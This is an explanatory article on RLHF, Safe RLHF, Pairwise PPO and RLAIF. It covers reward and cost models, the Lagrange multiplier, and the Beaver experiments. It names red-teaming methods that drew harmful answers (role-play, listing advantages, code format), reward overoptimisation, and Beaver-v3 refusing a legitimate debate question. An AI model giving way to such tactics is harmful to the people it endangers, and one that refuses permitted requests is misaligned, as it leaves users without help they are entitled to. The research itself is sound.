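# Safe RLHF, Pairwise PPO and RLAIF: three variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback

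## What does standard RLHF do, and what does each variant change?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second network. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summarisation, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Another part is reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers without human judgment.

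Three variants of the standard RLHF procedure appeared in 2022 and 2023. Safe RLHF, from Peking University, scores helpfulness and harm separately and sets a limit on harm. Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), from the University of California, Berkeley, changes the algorithm that uses the scores to train the model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI model for some or all of the judging.

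### The three stages

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining on web text teaches it to continue documents, which is different from answering questions. Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model. It outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, outputs the name and the dates in office, then stops.

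Most later work follows the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages.

**Supervised fine-tuning.** About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts, producing the SFT model. But good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer to imitate, according to Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (which shares its title with Lambert's book). People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

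**Reward modelling.** Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The OpenAI team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model whose final layer is replaced with an output that gives a single number for a prompt and answer.

**Reinforcement learning.** The SFT model becomes the policy, the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. It writes answers to about 31,000 more prompts, which need no human labels, and the reward model scores the answers. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more probable. The team could then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process.

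### From comparisons to a score

Nobody tells the reward model what number an answer deserves. It has only a record of which answer won, and the bridge from wins to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the notation of Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for prompt $x$ is

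$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(y_w,x)}}{e^{R(y_w,x)} + e^{R(y_l,x)}} = \sigma\big(R(y_w,x) - R(y_l,x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $R$ is the score. If one answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.2, the gap is 1 and the probability is $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5.

Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

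$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(y_w,x) - R(y_l,x)\big)\big]$$

over the comparisons, with $y_w$ always the answer that won. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the labeller chose the answer that scores 1.2, and about 1.31 if the labeller chose the other one. The larger loss pushes the two scores towards each other and, if labellers keep disagreeing with the model, past each other. Some disagreement is unavoidable: InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

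The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 fit the data exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.2. The arbitrary offset can also differ from one prompt to the next. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by the same amount so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. This fixes the overall level but doesn't remove any differences in offset between prompts.

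### The objective and the KL penalty

The policy could now simply chase the highest score. Standard RLHF holds it back with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y,x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

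The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single sampled answer, the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. If an answer is eight times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model, the penalty is $\beta \times 2.08$, or about 0.21 points of reward when $\beta$ is 0.1.

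*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing the policy as it moves away from the reference model. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from that text. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### One step of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented PPO as a general reinforcement learning method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO was later applied to RLHF, where it needs four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of the policy as the reference model, the reward model, and a value model (or critic), which predicts the reward expected from a given point in an answer. InstructGPT's value model started as a copy of its reward model.

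In each training step, the current policy, which PPO calls $\pi_{\text{old}}$, samples an answer to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores each answer. The training code adds that score to the last token's reward and subtracts a KL penalty at every token. Suppose the total reward for one answer is 1.2.

Whether 1.2 is good depends on the prompt. On an easy prompt every answer may score above 1, and raising the probability of all of them would teach the policy very little. PPO therefore compares the reward with the value model's prediction. If that prediction was 0.5 before the first token, the answer did 0.7 better than expected, and 0.7 is its advantage. PPO computes an advantage for every token $t$, from the prediction errors

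$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, $V$ is the value model's prediction and $r_t$ is the reward credited to token $t$. The discount $\gamma$ is usually 1 for language models. If $\lambda$ is also 1, the sum reduces to the reward received from token $t$ onward minus the reward predicted, as in the example. With a smaller $\lambda$, the estimate relies more on the value model's later predictions, which makes it steadier but passes on the value model's mistakes. This method is called generalized advantage estimation.

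Next comes the update, with its clip. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the token under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10. Gradient steps raise that probability until it reaches 0.12. There the ratio is 1.2, the objective goes flat, and the token exerts no further pull. A token with a negative advantage stops mattering once its ratio falls to 0.8. If an update has moved a token in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the unclipped term in force, so later steps can still correct it.

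According to Lambert, PPO usually takes one to four gradient steps per batch. The value model is trained at the same time to minimize the squared error of its predictions. The updated policy then becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and generates new answers for the next batch. This cycle often repeats for thousands of batches.

Clipping restrains how far the policy moves from its own recent version in a single round of updates. The KL penalty instead penalizes the policy's total distance from the SFT model, which can still grow large over many small clipped updates.

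### Overoptimisation, and a route without PPO

Moving the policy far from its starting point is risky because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As a policy was optimised against a small model, its score from the large model rose at first and then fell, while its score from the small model kept rising. This is called reward overoptimisation, and in practice it can show up as repetitive or padded answers. In these runs, the KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early. It stopped the policy from drifting further but did not improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting point, although Gao and colleagues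 warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

The KL distance worth allowing depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a rule under which this distance grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount to it.

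Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective without PPO. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Read backwards, this expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels whenever two answers to the same prompt are compared. Call the part that survives $h(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the score gives

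$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big].$$

DPO turns training into a classification problem on stored preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy. Overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods.

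### Three problems with the standard procedure

**Standard RLHF uses one score for both helpfulness and harmlessness.** The two often conflict. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer, where a complete, well-organised reply is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. An annotator who can give only one verdict has to weigh the two qualities, and the reward model is trained on that verdict without any record of how they were weighed. InstructGPT's labellers prioritised helpfulness when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the model was judged by different priorities from those used to train it. In Safe RLHF, annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The method trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and maximises reward subject to a limit on expected cost.

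**PPO uses absolute reward scores, although the reward model is trained only on differences between answers.** Adding the same offset to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't affect which answer is preferred, but PPO's value model has to learn that offset to estimate advantages correctly. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes this as one cause of PPO's instability. The problem is limited to PPO's updates during training, since Rafailov and colleagues show that such offsets don't change the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. The paper's method, P3O, samples two answers to each prompt and updates the policy from the difference between their rewards, which removes the need for a value model. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also avoid a value model, by comparing the rewards of several answers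 to the same prompt.

**Human labels are slow and costly.** For InstructGPT, OpenAI had to screen and train contractors, write detailed instructions for each task and answer questions in a shared chat room. Lambert mentions data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, which most open research groups can't afford. Collecting more comparisons also brings steeply diminishing returns. In the analysis by Aouad and colleagues, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Where data is the bottleneck, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million would raise the gain by only about 40%. RLAIF reduces the cost by having an AI labeller compare or score the answers. Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing the human probability of preferring an answer with an AI's estimate of it, so the saving is worthwhile only to the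 extent that the two agree.

The table sets out where each variant departs from the standard procedure.

| Variant | Component changed | What takes its place | Left as in standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | The reward signal and the objective | Separate reward and cost models; a limit on expected cost | Human annotators; Bradley–Terry comparisons; PPO-style updates |
| P3O | The optimiser | Updates from the reward difference between two answers; no value model | Human labels; the reward model; the KL penalty; the principle of clipping |
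| RLAIF | The source of judgements | An AI labeller, for some or all comparisons or scores | The KL-penalised objective; a free choice of optimiser |

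## How does Safe RLHF train for helpfulness while limiting harm?

Safe RLHF keeps the stages of standard RLHF but changes what annotators record and what PPO maximises. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model built on Meta's LLaMA, and ran the whole procedure three times, each time beginning with new labels on the latest model's answers.

### Judging help and harm separately

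The annotation scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a sister project at Peking University. An annotator first reads a question together with one answer and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm and misinformation about law or safety. The annotator labels the pair "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. The label covers the question and answer together because a good answer can make a harmful question safe. For example, when a user states a prejudice, the pair is safe if the model rebuts it and unsafe if the model agrees.

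The annotator then ranks several labelled answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The guidelines tell annotators to ignore law and morality when ranking helpfulness, so if someone asks for a crime plan, the more detailed and workable plan ranks higher. For harmlessness, a refusal that adds advice, facts or the legal position ranks above a bare refusal, though both are safe. The harmlessness ranking must be consistent with the earlier safety labels, so an unsafe answer can never rank above a safe one.

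In one example, a user asks for help in becoming a serial killer. Answer A declines, while answer B begins to explain the planning, patience and mental strength required. The annotator ranks B as more helpful and A as more harmless, and labels A safe and B unsafe.

Ji and colleagues split annotation into two stages after a one-pass approach failed. For the first two weeks, annotators judged safety and ranked the answers together. The annotators and researchers disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer counts as harmful, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The team had to discard much of the ranking data, because a harmlessness ranking is of little use if the safety label it depends on is wrong. Moving to 14 explicit categories of harm raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

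The annotation guidelines exclude correctness from helpfulness, and they count a false statement as harmful only if it bears on safety, law or morality. For example, they label as safe an answer that wrongly places a Ukrainian presidential election on 6 January 2021. They do count a strong opinion on current politics as unsafe. Safe RLHF therefore limits harm as these guidelines define it and as about 70 annotators applied them. Ji and colleagues list the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds as a limitation.

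The larger BeaverTails release holds 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 question-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of its questions come from prompts that Anthropic had collected to provoke harmful replies, and 55% of the labels are "unsafe". Annotators agreed on about 82% of safety labels but only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons, probably because it is easier to judge whether one answer is safe than to compare two.

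For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues collected three to six answers to each prompt and compared every pair, for a total of 3 to 15 comparisons per prompt. Of roughly 200 candidate annotators, 70 passed an entry test that required 90% accuracy. The researchers rechecked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the labels they checked. Each round took about two weeks of annotation and a week of quality control, and the labels cost about $70,000 in total.

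Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset had already separated helpfulness from harmlessness, but annotators judged each pair of answers on only one of the two. According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations and the more harmful reply in adversarial ones. Each pair in BeaverTails is judged on both, so it shows directly where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) extended the BeaverTails scheme to 19 harm categories and added three levels of severity, and *Safe RLHF-V* applies it to models that take images as well as text.

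### The reward model and the cost model

The two rankings produce two datasets over the same pairs of answers. Safe RLHF trains a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness data, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as standard RLHF.

The harmlessness data $\mathcal{D}_C$ trains a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. In this dataset the "winner" $y_w$ is the *more harmful* answer of the pair. Answer B, with its advice for the aspiring serial killer, is therefore the winner in both datasets. Each answer also carries a sign $s$, which is $+1$ if the annotator labelled it unsafe and $-1$ if safe. The loss is

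$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_C}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(y_w,x) - C(y_l,x)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_C}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w,x)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l,x)\big)\big].$$

The cost model's loss combines a Bradley–Terry term, as in the reward model's loss, with a classification term that pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below zero.

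Without the classification half of the loss, a limit on cost would have no meaning, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Suppose the cost model gives B a cost of 2 and A a cost of $-1$. The comparison half of the loss is 0.05. If the costs were 7 and 4 instead, the comparison half would still be 0.05, although both answers would now be scored as unsafe. The classification half would rise from 0.44 to about 4.02, nearly all of it because A, a safe answer, has a positive cost. That increase is enough for training to push both scores back down.

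When Dai and colleagues trained a harm model on rankings alone, it correctly predicted 69.5% of preferences but only 55.4% of safety labels. No threshold on its scores separated safe answers from unsafe ones.

Dai and colleagues show that the classification term is itself a set of Bradley–Terry comparisons. Imagine, for each prompt, an answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to zero. The probability that answer $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$ is then

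$$P(y \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(y,x) - C(y_0,x)\big) = \sigma\big(C(y,x)\big).$$

An "unsafe" label means that $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$, and a "safe" label means that it is less harmful, which has probability $\sigma(-C(y,x))$. In both cases the term in the loss is $\log\sigma(s\,C(y,x))$. No one has to write $y_0$ or know what it would contain, because the label gives the result of the comparison.

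This means that each cost corresponds roughly to a probability that the answer is unsafe. A cost of 0 means a 50% chance, a cost of 2 means about 88%, and a cost of $-3$ means about 5%. Costs for different prompts are also on the same scale, since every prompt has its own $y_0$ with a cost of zero. Averaging costs over prompts therefore makes sense, and Safe RLHF depends on that average.

Rankings give the cost model information that safety labels can't. The first round of training data had about 31,300 pairs of answers. Both answers were unsafe in 13,687 of them and both were safe in 12,811, so in about 85% of pairs the answers have the same label and only the ranking shows which is worse. In the remaining pairs, the rule that safe answers outrank unsafe ones keeps the two halves of the loss consistent.

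### The limit on cost

With a zero point in place, the goal is easy to write down. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, should earn as much reward as possible while never giving an answer with positive cost:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(y,x)\le 0 \;\text{ for all } x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x).$$

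Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce this. A language model gives nonzero probability to almost every string of tokens, so the condition, read literally, would rule out nearly every policy. Training also uses only a sample of answers, which is enough to estimate averages but not to prove that no bad answer exists.

Dai and colleagues therefore train on a weaker condition. Define

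$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] + d,$$

with both averages taken over prompts and the policy's own answers. The problem becomes

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta) \le 0.$$

This constraint requires the average cost to be no higher than $-d$. It comes from safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to earn reward while keeping some running cost under a limit. The constant $d$ is a safety margin, which Dai and colleagues describe in their conference slides as a hyper-parameter "to overshoot the constraint". They set it to 0 in the first round and to 3 in the second and third, so in those later rounds the average answer had to be well inside the safe region. The average can still meet the limit when some answers are harmful, if others are very safe. A larger $d$ leaves less room for this but doesn't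 rule it out.

### From the limit to a training loss

Gradient descent minimises a single number and has no built-in way to respect a limit. The Lagrangian method folds the limit into that number by attaching a weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, to the constraint:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big].$$

This is the same problem because the inner maximum rules out any policy that breaks the limit. For such a policy, $J_C$ is positive, so raising $\lambda$ makes the bracket arbitrarily large, and the policy cannot be the minimum. If a policy meets the limit, the inner maximum is $-J_R$, because the best $\lambda$ is zero when $J_C$ is negative and the $\lambda$ term vanishes when $J_C$ is zero. The outer minimum is therefore reached by the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the limit.

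In practice, training never fully solves the inner problem. It alternates between updating the policy at the current $\lambda$ and slightly adjusting $\lambda$, so the policy can exceed the limit for a while before $\lambda$ rises enough to correct it. With a fixed $\lambda$, the method would reduce to subtracting a weighted cost from the reward, which is the "reward shaping" that Dai and colleagues used as a baseline.

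The policy update uses PPO's clipped objective twice. One copy, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}_R$, uses advantages computed from the reward. The other, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}_C$, has the same form but uses advantages computed from the cost, which means that training also has to predict the expected cost at each point in an answer. The two combine as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\Big[\mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}_C(\theta)\Big].$$

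Training on the reward or cost PPO loss alone would raise the corresponding score. The minus sign reverses the effect of the cost loss, so training raises reward and lowers cost.

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the size of the update steady. The reward has a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost has a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which always add up to 1. The weights are equal at $\lambda = 1$, and the cost has 80% of the weight at $\lambda = 4$. Without the division, a large multiplier would produce large updates, so a policy with a safety problem would also become unstable.

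Leaving the clip aside, each token has a single combined advantage,

$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{\hat{A}^R_t - \lambda\,\hat{A}^C_t}{1+\lambda}.$$

OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, combines the reward and cost advantages in its Lagrangian version of PPO before applying the clip. This order is cleaner. The formula that Dai and colleagues print clips the two terms separately, and the minus sign before the cost term then puts its clip on the wrong side. If a token's cost advantage is positive because the answer was more harmful than expected, training should lower the token's probability. With Safe RLHF's setting of $\epsilon = 0.1$, it should stop once the ratio to the old probability has fallen to 0.9. In the printed formula, the cost term keeps pushing the probability down below that ratio. Its gradient is zero above 1.1, where the token's probability has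 risen and most needs correcting.

### Where the KL penalty goes

Safe RLHF has both a reward and a cost to which it could attach the KL penalty, and the choice affects how the penalty responds to $\lambda$. Write $k_t = \log\big(\pi_\theta(a_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t)\big)$ for the drift from the reference model at token $a_t$, given the prompt and earlier tokens. The 2023 preprint by Dai and colleagues splits the penalty evenly:

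$$\hat{r}_t = r_t - \tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t, \qquad \hat{c}_t = c_t + \tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t.$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost before the penalty, both credited to the last token. Drift thus counts as a loss of reward and also as extra cost. Putting both into the normalised combination gives

$$\frac{\hat{r}_t - \lambda \hat{c}_t}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r_t - \lambda c_t}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,k_t.$$

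The multiplier has cancelled out of the last term, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't depend on $\lambda$. If the whole penalty were applied to the reward, it would shrink to $\beta k_t/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 4$ it would be a fifth of its full size, and the policy would be freest to move away from the reference model when it was breaking the limit on harm.

In the conference version, Dai and colleagues instead print the full $\beta$ in both places, which makes the constant term $\beta k_t$ rather than $\tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t$. The cancellation works either way, but with their $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty per unit of drift is 0.1 in the conference version and 0.05 in the other. Anyone reproducing the method would have to choose which to use.

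The KL penalty doesn't hold the final policy close to Alpaca-7B, because Alpaca-7B is the reference model only in the first round. In each later round, the reference is the model that the previous round produced. An extra term in the loss counteracts this drift by continuing to train the policy to imitate Alpaca's example answers. Its weight falls from 8 in the first round to 2 and then 1.

### Updating the multiplier

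After the policy changes, the training code estimates $J_C$ from a moving average of recent costs and updates the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda' = \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,J_C.$$

This is a gradient ascent step on the $\lambda J_C$ term of the Lagrangian, taken in $\ln\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, with step size $\alpha$. The derivative of $\lambda J_C$ with respect to $\ln\lambda$ is $\lambda J_C$. Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive without clipping it at zero.

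The third round began with $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and $d = 3$. Suppose the average cost is $-1$. This is below zero, which is safe, but above the required limit of $-3$, so $J_C = -1 + 3 = 2$. The update gives $\ln\lambda' = 0 + 0.04 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.08$, and $\lambda'$ is about 1.08. If the average cost is $-5$ instead, $J_C = -2$, $\ln\lambda' = -0.08$ and $\lambda'$ is about 0.92.

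To see the effect on the next policy update, suppose an answer is both more helpful and more harmful than expected, with a reward advantage of 1.00 and a cost advantage of 0.95.

| Average cost | $J_C$ | New $\lambda$ | Share of reward in the update | Share of cost | Combined advantage of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ (limit broken) | $2$ | 1.08 | 48% | 52% | $-0.014$ |
| $-3$ (exactly at the limit) | $0$ | 1.00 | 50% | 50% | $+0.025$ |
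| $-5$ (limit met with room) | $-2$ | 0.92 | 52% | 48% | $+0.064$ |

When the model exceeds the harm limit, the combined advantage turns negative and training makes the answer less likely. When the model is safely below the limit, training makes the same answer more likely. An answer with extra cost gains probability only if its reward advantage is more than $\lambda$ times its cost advantage. One update changes the multiplier $\lambda$ by only 8%, so a brief violation has little effect, but a persistent one keeps increasing the penalty for harm.

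The margin $d$ affects the policy only through updates to the multiplier $\lambda$. It is a constant, so it has no gradient, and the cost advantages don't contain it. The zero point of the cost model also affects the policy only through these updates, because an advantage compares a cost with the expected cost and any common offset cancels. The classification term gives the multiplier update a meaningful zero, so that $\lambda$ rises and falls at the right times.

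Because $\lambda$ appears on the right-hand side of the update, the multiplier moves faster when it is large. With $J_C$ fixed at 2 and $\alpha$ at 0.04, $\lambda$ takes more than a hundred updates to climb from 0.1 to 1, but only thirteen to go from 1 to above 10. The method is therefore slow to react to new harm after a long stretch of safe behaviour has driven $\lambda$ close to zero. Once $\lambda$ is high, a continuing violation can quickly leave the reward with almost no influence on the update. Dai and colleagues restarted the multiplier in each round, at 1, then 0.5, then 1, so a low value from one round never carried over into the next.

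## What did the Safe RLHF experiments find?

Dai and colleagues tested Safe RLHF in 2023 on a model with seven billion parameters, which was small and already dated when they published. Over three rounds of training, the share of test prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from more than half to about one in forty. It is hard to tell which part of the method produced this fall, because the rounds changed several things at once and the ablations (runs that remove or replace one part of the method) stop after the first round.

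### From Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3

The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Prompts for the first round came from public datasets. Before each later round, researchers attacked the latest model, a practice called red-teaming, and added prompts of the kinds that had worked. In one attack, they asked Beaver-v1 for the ideal murder weapon. The model declined, then suggested a small concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun, and then declined again. They also succeeded by asking the model to play a role, to list the advantages of something harmful, or to answer in a fixed format such as a Python program.

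| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Prompts from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Answer pairs with both answers unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Highest average cost allowed | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The test set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Alpaca-7B's rate is high because many of the prompts were meant to provoke harmful answers, so neither rate is an estimate of how often the models would give such answers in ordinary use.

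Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs. Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. A larger gap between two models' scores means that the higher-scoring one wins more often. The last two columns below show Beaver-v3's expected win rate (the share of comparisons it would win), calculated from each gap with the standard chess formula.

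| Beaver-v3 against Alpaca-7B | Elo gain, human judges | Elo gain, GPT-4 | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +363.86 | +244.91 | 89% | 80% |
| Harmlessness | +237.98 | +268.31 | 80% | 82% |

Dai and colleagues call the two sets of judgements "almost consistent". The judgements agree on the direction of change, but the human judges saw a much larger gain in helpfulness. Part of the gap may be because GPT-4's instructions for judging helpfulness include factual accuracy and reliable sources, while the guidelines for human annotators leave out correctness.

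The gain in helpfulness is more puzzling, because those guidelines rank a workable crime plan above a refusal, and Beaver-v3 refuses to give such plans far more often than Alpaca-7B does. The PKU-Alignment team's project page, *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF*, gives an example from an early Beaver model. A user has stolen a necklace and wants to avoid the police. Alpaca-7B advises destroying the evidence and moving away, while Beaver advises the user to confess. On a literal reading of the guidelines, Alpaca-7B's answer is more helpful. Part of the explanation may be that judges rewarded longer, more detailed refusals. The Beaver-v3 refusals printed in the paper run to a full paragraph, with legal points and suggestions of where to find help.

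Some of those refusals also look excessive. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 gave arguments about class sizes and limited resources, and the researchers counted its answer as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 refused to answer, though a student preparing for a debate could reasonably ask the question. The paper doesn't separately test how often Beaver-v3 refuses legitimate requests.

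### One combined label or two

To test the value of judging helpfulness and safety separately, Dai and colleagues asked annotators for a single overall preference on each pair of answers from the first round, then ran standard RLHF with PPO on those preferences. Annotators agreed with one another on 61.65% of the overall preferences, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Researchers who rechecked a sample of the overall preferences agreed with fewer than 80% of them, compared with at least 90% for the separate labels.

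These figures support the idea that a single verdict confuses annotators, but the effect is modest and other projects don't show the same pattern. The BeaverTails annotators also judged the qualities separately, yet agreed only about as often as the combined-label annotators did here. OpenAI's contractors gave one overall verdict for InstructGPT and agreed more often than any of these groups. Training, instructions and the choice of answers to compare probably affect agreement at least as much as the number of labels does.

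The model trained on combined labels became much more helpful than Alpaca-7B but gained much less in harmlessness than the Safe RLHF model. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the combined-label run also had no cost model and no limit on harm. A cleaner test would compare that run with one that used separate labels and a fixed weight on cost. Dai and colleagues plot both kinds of run on one chart but don't discuss the comparison.

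### Fixed weights against the adaptive multiplier

The most direct test of the Lagrange multiplier replaces it with a constant. This baseline, reward shaping, trains the policy on

$$R_\nu(y,x) = R(y,x) - \nu\,C(y,x),$$

where $\nu$ stays the same throughout training. Dai and colleagues tried seven values: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the Safe RLHF model still did better than either.

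In theory, the adaptive multiplier shouldn't reach a trade-off that every fixed weight misses. If the multiplier settles at some value $\lambda^*$, the training objective from then on is to maximise $R - \lambda^* C$, the same as in a run with $\nu$ fixed at $\lambda^*$, apart from differences in the KL penalty. So either the best fixed weight lies between the seven that the researchers tried, or the path of training matters. The second explanation is plausible because the training curve for Beaver-v1 covers only about 300 steps, and a multiplier that rises while answers are unsafe and falls afterwards may produce more improvement in that time than a constant does.

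The comparison at extreme weights is also not entirely fair, because Safe RLHF divides its combined update by $1+\lambda$ and the reward-shaping formula has no such division. Unless the code does some rescaling, the cost term at a weight of 100 would be so large that the KL penalty would have little effect. This could explain some of the damage at high weights.

Dai and colleagues did select checkpoints the same way for each method. They used a small human evaluation and scoring models trained on data from all three rounds to pick a checkpoint from before overoptimisation set in. But GPT-4 alone judged the final comparison, and the paper gives no error bars or repeat runs. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the adaptive multiplier saves a search over weights, but weaker evidence that it outperforms a well-chosen constant.

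### A plain classifier as the cost signal

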